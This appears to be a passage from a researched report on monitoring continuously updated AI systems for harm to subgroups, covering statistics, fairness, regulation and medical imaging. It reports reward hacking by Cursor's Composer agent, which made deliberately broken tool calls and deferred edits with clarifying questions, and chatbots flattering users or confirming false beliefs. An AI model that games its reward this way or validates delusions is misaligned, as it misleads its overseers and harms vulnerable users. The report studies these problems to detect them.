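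Since then, OpenAI has had clinicians judge replies from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain, but differences this large are probably real.

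An average can hide the benefit of a repair as well as a harm. When OpenAI tested a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise developing risks of self-harm or violence, users in everyday chats showed no meaningful preference for or against replies that used it. An operator that chose updates by user preference alone would have no reason to keep the feature. OpenAI also faced commercial pressure against such safety changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

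### High ratings for conversations that may mislead

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct evidence on whether real users reward replies that are bad for them. The researchers used a privacy-protecting tool called Clio to have language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or that the user was handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI.

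Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude might confirm that someone was the target of a conspiracy or had a divine identity. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all of Claude's conversations would therefore mostly reflect uses where the problem is rare.

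Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate dataset of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment and within different subject areas.

Ratings were more mixed in conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, which makes sense because someone who has come to believe a false claim has no reason to complain about it. Ratings were well below average when users had let the AI make a moral judgement or decision for them that went against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it.

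Sharma and colleagues caution that people who rate conversations are not typical users, and that each rating covers a whole conversation rather than one reply. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer, so the higher approval could come from differences in who has these conversations. The classifiers also make mistakes, and they processed one conversation at a time from one company's product. The study shows that approval and risk often occur together, but it does not show that the same user would rate a riskier reply more highly.

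Training does not necessarily pass this pattern on. Companies often train with a *preference model*, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had it choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked without it. It was less of a problem than raw thumbs-up clicks would have been, but it did not protect users either.

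### Do real users expose a model's tricks?

Cursor's engineers are more optimistic about learning from real use. Each update cycle of their coding agent, Composer, takes five hours, uses billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions and includes automated tests before release. Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and delay fell by 10.3%.

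They also describe two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0. Trying a task with a 30% chance of success then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

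In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on the code it wrote and it could not lose points for code it had not written. This was harder to recognise as a fault because asking is often the right thing to do. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply without a correction, but Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

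Both tricks would do the most harm to programmers whose tasks the model often fails at, for instance because they work with an unusual language or an old codebase. Most other users would seldom encounter either trick. Cursor has not published results by subgroup, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in this kind of system, because people trying to get work done may reject output that a benchmark would reward. They write that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for code, because a programmer can run it, see that it fails and undo the edit within minutes, and the undone edit then becomes negative feedback for the model.

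The argument works only if users notice a problem, object to it and have their objections recorded in the reward, and each of these conditions can fail. Cursor's users surely noticed some of the broken tool calls, but the company was discarding the examples that would have recorded their annoyance. The company discovered the decline in editing through its own tracking and mentions no complaints from users. In the booking experiment, users could not see the error. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs were satisfied with the conversations that encouraged those beliefs.

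The GPT-4o episode supports both sides. Users noticed the April version's extreme flattery within two days, far sooner than OpenAI's tests would have. But they did not force OpenAI to withdraw the milder March version, and people who were coming to depend on it were unlikely to object.

### When badly served users leave

A user can also react to a bad product by using it less or giving it up, and then the operator stops getting data from them. This loss of data can begin while people still use the product. Jackson and colleagues report that a new model for Cursor's autocomplete made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with far fewer interruptions. But under the simplified rule described earlier, which hides any suggestion with less than a 25% chance of acceptance, someone who would accept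 20% of suggestions in a rare language would see none. They would then provide no feedback for the next round of training.

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues analysed what happens when people stop using a system altogether. In their model, users' chance of staying depends on how well the system serves their group, new users arrive at a steady rate, and the operator retrains the system on its current users. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. If worse service causes some of its members to leave, the group has even less influence on the next round of training.

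A small example shows the cycle. Suppose a speech recogniser has one setting, *x*, between 0 and 1. It works best at 0 for 800 majority users and at 1 for 200 minority users. Each majority user's score is $100(1 - x^2)$, and each minority user's score is $100(1 - (1-x)^2)$. Each update sets *x* to the minority's share of users, *b*, because that maximises the average score. After each update, each group loses 0.5% of its users for every point its score is below 100. For simplicity, no new users join.

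| Update | Majority users | Minority users | Setting *x* | Majority score | Minority score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 0.20 | 96.0 | 36.0 | 84.0 |
| 2 | 784 | 136 | 0.15 | 97.8 | 27.4 | 87.4 |
| 3 | 775 | 87 | 0.10 | 99.0 | 19.1 | 91.0 |
| 4 | 772 | 52 | 0.06 | 99.6 | 12.1 | 94.1 |

The average rises by 10 points while the minority's score falls by two thirds and nearly three quarters of its members leave. Much of the rise is a mix shift, caused by the minority's shrinking share of users. If the groups had kept their original 80/20 shares, the average would have fallen from 84.0 to 82.1.

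These updates would also pass an A/B test. At the second update, the old setting would score 87.1 among the 920 remaining users and the new one 87.4. That comparison is valid for those users, but it leaves out the 64 minority users who have already left. Monitoring can detect the problem by listing everyone who used the product before the first update and checking how many from each slice still use it.

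Hashimoto and colleagues also show that a system can start out fair and become unfair. In the example, if the two groups were the same size, the best setting would be 0.5 and both would score 75. But if one group shrank slightly by chance, the next update would move the setting away from that group, more of its members would leave, and the same decline would begin.

They propose training for the worst-off group above a chosen minimum size instead of for the average, without needing to know who belongs to which group. They tested this in simulations and in a text-autocomplete task with real participants, where it made minority users more satisfied. In the example above, it would keep the setting at 0.5 and both groups at 75. Ordinary training would raise the average from 75 to 84, so an operator who judged updates by the average would reject this approach.

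This mathematical result shows what can happen. How far it applies to a particular product depends on whether badly served people leave. Some stay, like the people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, who spent many hours a day with ChatGPT as it reinforced their false beliefs. In a system that learns from every message, such people would supply more of the training data than satisfied users who ask one question and log off.

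## Choosing which subgroups to watch in advance

People harmed by an update may keep giving it good ratings, or they may leave and disappear from the data. Monitors cannot rely on them to come forward, so they need a written list of subgroups to watch before the update goes out. Writing the list first also makes the results more believable, because someone who picks subgroups after seeing the data can nearly always find one that got worse.

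A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Collect candidate slices.
2. Rank them by severity, plausibility, size and whether anyone can measure the outcome.
3. For each slice, choose at least one measure that training does not push up.
4. Decide what to compare the slice with and how large a decline to tolerate.
5. Calculate how many cases the comparison needs, and find another method for slices that are too small.
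6. Add the combinations of attributes that someone has a reason to worry about.

The monitor should date the list and revise it after every incident.

### Where candidate slices come from

A good way to start is to list the worst harms the product could cause. A health assistant could give a wrong dose, and a coding agent could delete a live database. Whoever monitors the product can then identify the people exposed to each harm, such as parents asking about children's medicines.

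Discrimination law protects other traits worth watching, including sex, ethnicity, disability and age. These belong on the list even if nothing has gone wrong, but legislators did not choose them to predict where models fail. The list should also include unprotected traits that matter in the product, such as network strength at LinkedIn.

The list should also include every subgroup harmed in a past incident. If an update once broke the software of customers who need an exact output format, a later update could do it again. Complaints help identify these subgroups, but only when users can see the problem.

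Other slices come from conditions known to make models fail, such as a rare language, an old device or an unusual task. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from hospitals, including a new blood test for heart damage whose results are not comparable with the old test's. Patients at hospitals that have just switched tests would form a slice. Long conversations often cause problems too, but an update can change how long conversations are, so the slice should be users who had long conversations before the update was tested.

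The last source is groups whose feedback is likely to mislead, such as people who want a chatbot to encourage a bad decision and people who never rate its answers. Recorded outcomes can mislead too. Dolin and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicts which patients will be readmitted. Extra care keeps some patients from returning, so a model retrained on their records will underestimate their risk, and the hospital may then give less care to the patients who most needed it.

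### Ranking the candidates

The table ranks four slices for an imaginary general-purpose assistant. The shares are illustrative.

| Slice | Worst likely harm | Reason to expect it | Share of users | How to watch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of suicidal intent before the test | Death | Training on ratings can reward agreement | 0.15% | Clinicians mark replies to a fixed set of test conversations |
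| Asks about medicines in Portuguese | Poisoning | Less training data than in English | 2% | Pharmacists mark a sample of answers |
| Needs an exact output format | Broken software | An earlier update caused it | 5% | Software checks every answer |
| Uses an old phone | Slow replies | The new version is larger | 10% | Software records the delay |

The severity and plausibility of a harm should decide whether a slice goes on the list, and the slice's size and measurability should mostly decide how to monitor it. Ranking slices by severity multiplied by the number of people exposed can drop the smallest ones, where an average hides losses best. For a slice of 0.15% of users, an A/B test may have too little data to be useful, but a clinician can still read 200 replies from each version.

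Each subgroup added to the list is another chance of a false alarm, and guarding against false alarms takes more data, so the list cannot grow indefinitely. It is probably better to test a short list fully at every update and review a longer one occasionally than to keep one long list without enough data to test it.

### Choosing a measure for each slice

A proxy metric that the system is trained on is not enough on its own to detect harm, because it can rise among the users an update harms, as thumbs-up ratings did in the earlier therapy example. An automated judge has the same problem once its scores become a training reward, because the model can learn to get high scores without helping users.

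Each slice therefore needs a measure that isn't used to train the model. Software can check whether a booking exists, experts can grade a sample of answers, and a support team can count customers who come back with the same problem. User ratings are still worth recording, because if they rise in a slice while expert grades fall, whoever is monitoring the system has strong reason to suspect that the model has learned to please those users in ways that harm them.

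The best measure often arrives late, so hospitals use substitutes in the meantime. Dolin and colleagues give examples such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome. They warn that these substitutes add noise and can become less reliable over time. A monitor should check a substitute against the real outcome within the subgroup being watched, since it could work well for most patients and badly for that subgroup.

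The measure also has to count the right kind of error. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate, but its *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it identifies, is zero.

### Choosing what to compare with

A monitor can compare a subgroup's current score with its score under the previous version of the system, its score under a *frozen baseline* (one old version kept for reference), or a fixed minimum.

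Dolin and colleagues separate two tests. In a *deviation test*, $M_0$ is the score before release, $M_1$ is the score now, and $\tau$ is the largest decline the operator will tolerate. The test raises an alarm if the data show that

$$M_0 - M_1 > \tau .$$

A *threshold test* raises an alarm if the data show that $M_1$ is below a set minimum, regardless of the earlier score. Their paper argues for a position, reports no experiment, and covers models that predict or diagnose, not chatbots. But both tests need only a score, so they work just as well for a chatbot whose answers someone has marked.

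Their deviation test uses the score before release as its baseline, which matters a lot in a system with frequent updates. Suppose a slice's score starts at 90% and every update lowers it by 0.8 points. The operator has set alarms for a fall of more than 1 point from the previous version, a fall of more than 2 points from the frozen baseline, and a score below 85%.

| Update | Score in the slice | Fall from previous version | Fall from frozen baseline | Alarms |
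|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| 3 | 87.6% | 0.8 | 2.4 | Frozen baseline |
| 7 | 84.4% | 0.8 | 5.6 | Frozen baseline and floor |
| 10 | 82.0% | 0.8 | 8.0 | Frozen baseline and floor |

The comparison with the previous version never raises an alarm, even though the slice's error rate has risen from 10% to 18%. At one update every five hours, this increase would take about two days.

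Even with a tolerance of zero, monitoring would miss most of these declines, because they are small enough to be hard to tell from noise. With 680 cases per version, a standard test would detect each 0.8-point fall 6–7% of the time and would have a roughly even chance of missing all ten. The same test comparing the tenth update with the frozen baseline would detect the total 8-point fall about 99% of the time.

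To keep that comparison fair as users change, the operator can keep serving the frozen version to a small random share of them. If the answers can be checked, the operator can instead run new cases through both versions. The frozen version gradually goes out of date and becomes too easy to beat, so the operator will eventually have to replace it. Any decline so far should carry over to the new baseline. If a slice has already lost 1.5 of its permitted 2 points, it should have 0.5 left.

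Comparing each update with the previous version is still useful, because it shows which update caused a loss. It can also reveal a loss that a comparison with the frozen baseline would miss. If a slice rises from 90% to 95% and then drops to 91%, it is still above the 90% baseline but 4 points below the previous version.

Of these standards, only a fixed floor can reveal a slice the system has always served badly. But it can miss a large decline in a slice that is doing well. With a floor of 85%, a slice's accuracy could fall from 99% to 86%, with fourteen times as many errors, and raise no alarm. Monitoring an important slice therefore requires all three standards.

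Dolin and colleagues recommend the deviation test for demonstrating that performance has held up, but their version assumes that any decline is tolerable until the data show otherwise. With only 20 cases, a slice would usually pass even after a serious decline. For the most severe harms, it seems better to reverse the assumption and require evidence that rules out a decline larger than the tolerance, which statisticians call a *non-inferiority test*. If the slice's true performance stays at 90% and the tolerance is 5 points, the test needs about 450 cases per version to give the new version an 80% chance of passing, with a 5% chance of passing a version whose decline equals the tolerance.

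### How many cases a slice needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. To compare success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ under two versions, the number of cases needed from each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} .$$

The first bracket depends on how often the monitor accepts being wrong. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The second bracket measures how much results vary from case to case. For a fall from 90% to 85%,

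$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 680 .$$

If the slice is 2% of users and each user supplies one case, the test needs about 680 / 0.02 = 34,000 users per version. Testing 50 slices requires a stricter standard for each. The simplest way to set it is a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of slices, leaving 0.1% for each. This raises $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 3.29 and more than doubles the number of users needed.

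| | One slice tested | 50 slices tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the slice, per version | 680 | 1,485 |
| Users per version if the slice is 2% of users | 34,000 | 74,000 |
| Users per version if the slice is 0.15% of users | 455,000 | 990,000 |

Suppose a product has 500,000 users and gives the new version to 10% of them, the share that Meta typically used. About 1,000 people from a subgroup that makes up 2% of users will get it, which is enough to test one such subgroup but not 50.

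Detecting a fall half as large, from 90% to 87.5%, takes about 2,500 cases per version. Allowing a tolerance also raises the number of cases needed, because the test has to show that the fall exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, a real fall of 5 points takes about 1,900 cases to detect. Detecting a fall in sensitivity takes even more patients, because only those with the disease count as cases. If 1% of patients have the disease in a subgroup that makes up 2% of all patients, finding 680 cases takes about 3.4 million patients per version.

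Repeated requests from the same user also provide less information than requests from different users. If each user makes ten requests, and results from the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the test needs about 2,500 requests from 250 users.

*Oversampling* means taking more cases from a slice than its share would supply. It helps most when marking is expensive. Pharmacists marking a random sample of all answers need 34,000 from each version to get 680 from the 2% slice. They need only 3,400 if software picks out the slice first, so that it makes up 20% of the sample. The monitor then has to weight the slice back down to 2% before calculating an overall average.

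An operator could also oversample by giving the new version to half of the slice instead of a tenth. That would supply five times as many cases but expose five times as many people to a possible harm. For a severe harm, marking more of the existing answers is better.

*Pooling*, or combining related slices, can reduce or increase the number of users a test needs. Suppose five languages are each used by 2% of users, and an update lowers the rate for all five from 90% to 85%. The pooled slice is 10% of users, so the test needs 6,800 users per version instead of the 34,000 needed to test one language alone. But if the update affects only one of the languages, the pooled rate falls by just 1 point, and detecting the drop takes about 147,000 users per version. Pooling therefore makes sense only if the same fault would probably affect all the slices, for instance if the five languages share a script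 that the new version handles badly.

When answers can be marked right or wrong, running the same cases through both versions often reduces the number of cases needed the most. Suppose that, of all cases, 7% go from right to wrong with the new version and 2% go from wrong to right. Accuracy again falls by 5 points, but about 280 cases are enough to detect it because both versions are compared on the same cases. This test doesn't measure anything that depends on how people react, such as whether they give up.

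### Combinations of attributes

A list of slices that are each defined by one attribute can miss harm to people with a particular combination of two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. In a population that is half black and half white, with men making up half of each group, a model gives a positive decision only to black men and white women.

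| Share receiving a positive decision | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by gender can find no difference even when black women and white men never get a positive decision. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

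An update can do the same. Suppose users divide equally between phones and computers and, on each device, between English and Portuguese. The update raises success by 11 points for English on phones and Portuguese on computers, and lowers it by 9 points for the other two combinations. Phone users, computer users, English speakers and Portuguese speakers each gain 1 point on average, although half of all users are worse off.

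The perfect cancellation in these examples is artificial, but partial cancellation is common enough to matter. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fair often passed on single attributes but failed substantially on combinations of them.

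Watching every combination of attributes is impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 20 single slices and 180 pairs, and combinations of three or more add to the total. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking them all is computationally hard in the worst case. Combinations are also small. If 20% of users have one attribute, 10% have another and the two are unrelated, only 2% have both, which again requires 34,000 users per version.

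A monitor also cannot require that no subgroup does badly. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong, so groups must be defined independently of the errors. A sensible rule is to add a pair of attributes to the advance list when someone can explain why the two would interact. For a speech recogniser, the list would include older people with a strong regional accent, since age and accent both change how speech sounds. Automated searches can look through the remaining subgroups.

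### When the data do not record who belongs to a slice

Many operators do not know their users' ethnicity, disabilities or health. Collecting this information is risky because it could leak, or someone could use it to discriminate against the people the monitoring is meant to protect. Operators can manage without it in several ways, all imperfect.

An operator can build test cases for a group instead of identifying its members among the users. For example, it could pay people with different accents to record speech and run the recordings through every version of the model. This shows how the model handles those voices, but not what happens to real customers afterwards.

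It can also ask a random sample of users to volunteer the information in a survey. If 10% reply, it must invite 340,000 users per version to find 680 members of a subgroup that makes up 2% of users. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't.

Guessing membership from names or postcodes is easier, but errors make the harm look smaller. If 70% of the people the software places in a slice belong to it, and only those members suffer the 5-point fall, the measured fall is 3.5 points. Detecting it takes about 1,325 cases per version, nearly twice as many as a 5-point fall requires. Guessing also creates a sensitive record about each person, and some of those records will be wrong.

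European law is now less restrictive about collecting such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. Its new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows companies to process specially protected personal data for this purpose if strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

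For systems outside the Act's high-risk category, the article singles out cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which fairly describes a continuously optimised system. The article permits this work but doesn't require it. The deletion rule could make monitoring harder, because the next update might bring the bias back after the data needed to detect it have been deleted. Keeping other parties from accessing the data also makes an independent audit harder.

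### What the rules for medical devices require

Medical devices have some of the most developed rules for AI that changes after release. In the EU, medical devices that use AI come under both the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act (Manis, 2026, *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*). The Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor devices on the market. The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was updated in October 2026.

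From then on, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, under a written plan. The European Commission's *Article 72* lets device makers build this into the monitoring they already do. It does not specify subgroups, measures or tolerances. Providers must check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include practices for detecting bias, but they largely choose which subgroups to examine. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027.

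A substantial modification requires a new assessment before the system can stay on the market. For systems that keep learning, the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells consider it unclear how this exemption fits with the Medical Devices Regulation. Germany's TÜV association of testing organisations warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a pending reform might take medical devices out of the AI Act, which could change this arrangement.

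The US has a similar idea, the *predetermined change control plan*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives its current advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes an earlier version of this guidance, in which a plan contains the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still need a new application.

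FDA guidance does not itself create legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes. Broader FDA guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency hopes to finish it in fiscal year 2027. The FDA (2026) was still asking in August for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI.

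Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

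## Hidden stratification: failures inside categories that looked uniform

A list of subgroups drawn up in advance can miss important ones because many datasets record little more than a broad label. A set of chest scans may label some "lung cancer" without recording whether the tumour is solid or hazy, or near the centre of the lung or at its edge. A model could detect nearly all tumours of a common kind, miss most of a rare kind, and still score well on lung cancer overall.

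*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its name. In hidden stratification, a labelled category contains important subgroups that the data do not record, and a model may fail on them.

### Photographs with their finer labels hidden

Measuring the effect requires data with finer labels that researchers can hide from the model, then use to check it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues began with CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes. Each broad class contains five equally common narrow ones. Dolphins, for example, are one of the narrow classes in "marine mammals". They trained a model on the broad labels alone, then measured how often it assigned images from each narrow class to the right broad class. The worst narrow classes scored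 as much as 30 points below their broad class.

Dividing any class into five parts produces some differences by chance. When the researchers shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class, the variance between the parts fell by 66% on average, so chance explains only about a third of the original variance.

They then damaged the training data for one narrow class at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy.

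| Training data | Marine mammals | Dolphins only | Outdoor scenes | Mountains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69% | 78% | 87% | 90% |
| Three quarters of the narrow class removed | 65% | 64% | 82% | 71% |
| A quarter of the narrow class mislabelled | 67% | 73% | 82% | 73% |

Removing most of the dolphins from the training data lowered accuracy on dolphins by 14 points but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole by only 4. A system that keeps learning can lose training data in the same way when one kind of user leaves.

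### Missed fractures and collapsed lungs

The medical tests used three collections of X-rays. The main measure for two of them was the *AUC*, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the condition higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the model looked for | Measure | All cases | A subgroup it handled well | A subgroup it handled badly |
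|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | Moderately displaced fractures, 100% | Subtle fractures, 90.0% |
| Any abnormality in a limb | AUC | 0.91 | Metal implants, 0.98 | Worn joints, 0.76 |
| Pneumothorax | AUC | 0.87 | Patients with a chest drain, 0.94 | Patients without one, 0.77 |

The hip model missed subtle fractures at about five times the usual rate, although this was only about four of 38 patients. Worn joints were the most common abnormality in the limb X-rays, so a hidden subgroup need not be small. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the failure on worn joints matters much to patients, because joint wear is rarely urgent or unexpected.

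The pneumothorax result is more worrying. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. In the test data, 80% of the pneumothorax cases already had a drain. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain.

A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is at little further risk, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The model was therefore least reliable for the patients who most needed it, and the overall AUC of 0.87 did not reflect this.

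### Four conditions that make failure likely

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected models to fail on hidden subgroups under four conditions, and found evidence for each.

- Low prevalence: the model sees too few examples to learn from, as with the dolphins.
- Poor labels: the training data contain wrong answers for the subgroup. Radiologists had marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal.
- Subtle features: the signs are hard to see. Metal implants were rarer than worn joints, but they show up brightly on an X-ray and the model handled them well.
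- Spurious correlates: the model relies on something that often accompanies the condition without being part of it, such as a chest drain, and fails when it is absent.

A subgroup can meet several of these conditions at once. Small untreated pneumothoraces are also hard to see, so the model's reliance on chest drains probably explains only part of the gap.

The extreme case of low prevalence is a subgroup with no training examples. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image models on some subtypes of each broad class and tested them on others. Accuracy was 7 to 40 points lower on the unfamiliar subtypes, but the models' average confidence was only 2 to 16 points lower.

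They also degraded familiar images, for instance by blurring them, until one model had lost as much accuracy as it did on unfamiliar subtypes. The degraded images lowered its confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 points for the unfamiliar subtypes. Someone who monitors a system for falling confidence may therefore notice a dirty camera but miss an equal loss of accuracy on a new kind of patient.

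### Three ways to look, and what they cost

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of measuring hidden stratification.

| Method | How it works | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema completion | Experts define finer categories in advance and label the test data with them | Expert time for every case and category | Any category the experts left out, including new diseases and treatments |
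| Error auditing | An expert studies the model's mistakes and looks for a pattern | Less labelling, but close expert review | Rare subgroups and patterns the expert does not recognise |
| Algorithmic measurement | Software groups similar cases and compares their error rates | Little labelling, but an expert must still interpret the groups | Subgroups that the software cannot tell apart |

The finer labels for the photographs, hips and limbs are examples of schema completion, while an error audit revealed the chest drains. The researchers then tried a simple clustering algorithm, which groups cases that the model represents similarly. Among the pneumothorax cases, it produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of patients had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. An expert comparing the two would have a good chance of noticing the drains.

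The algorithm failed on the limb X-rays. Worn joints made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference too small to reveal the problem. The researchers also knew which subgroups they hoped to recover, which people monitoring a system usually do not.

### A model trained on finer labels

If missing labels cause hidden stratification, adding them might prevent it. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray model trained on data labelled for 124 findings, including chest drains.

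The researchers used 2,557 studies from Australia and the United States, each with one or more X-rays of the same patient. Three specialist radiologists labelled every study and could see the patient's earlier and later images. The researchers then calculated the AUC for four subgroups: patients without a drain, patients without air under the skin, patients without fractures, and patients who were not upright for the X-ray. They did this for simple pneumothorax and for tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form that pushes the organs in the chest to one side.

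Seah and colleagues treated an AUC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically important. A subgroup passed if the confidence interval, adjusted for eight comparisons, ruled out a shortfall that large. All eight subgroups passed. For simple pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without drains.

The margin is generous for such an accurate model, because a fall in AUC from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the share of pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The generous margin hardly matters for patients without drains, since the interval ruled out a shortfall of more than 0.002. For patients who were not upright, the AUC was 0.968 and the interval allowed a shortfall of up to 0.030, so that subgroup would have failed a margin of 0.02.

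Position was also the only one of the four properties missing from the training labels. Seah and colleagues see this as circumstantial evidence that the labels helped, but they note that a pneumothorax is harder to see when a patient is lying down.

Annalise.ai, which sells the model, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were employed by or seconded to the company. Oakden-Rayner, also an author, declared no competing interests. The test data came from the same population as the training data, so the model may do worse in other hospitals.

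The two studies show that one model can score well overall and still fail on untreated patients, and that another can avoid this failure. They do not establish that finer labels made the difference, because the models also differed in design and training data. Testing this properly would require training the same model with and without the extra labels. Seah and colleagues also checked only subgroups that people already suspected, so their result provides little evidence about performance on subgroups nobody has identified.

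### GEORGE: estimating the missing subgroups

In *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues proposed GEORGE, a four-step method that uses clusters in place of the missing labels.

1. Train an ordinary model on the broad labels.
2. Record how the model represents each example internally, using the numbers from the layer just before its output.
3. Within each broad class, cluster the examples with similar representations. Treat each cluster as an estimated subclass.
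4. Train a new model to do as well as possible on whichever cluster currently has the highest average loss.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example *i* and cluster *c* contains $n_c$ examples, step 4 instead minimises

$$\max_c \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} \ell_i .$$

Hashimoto and colleagues also trained for the worst-off group, but GEORGE first estimates what the groups are.

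Clustering should help because a model calculates its output from its internal representation. If the model treats two subgroups differently, their representations must differ too. A large gap in accuracy therefore implies some difference in the representations that a clustering algorithm might detect.

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four image tasks. The table shows accuracy in the worst subgroup for three of them.

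| Task | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Training with the true subgroup labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell land birds from water birds, when most appear on matching backgrounds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Tell digits below 5 from the rest, with few 8s to learn from | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Recognise blond hair, when few blond people in the photographs are men | 41.1% | 52.4% | 85.9% |

On these tasks GEORGE lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points. On the fourth task, classifying skin lesions, it made little difference to the worst subgroups.

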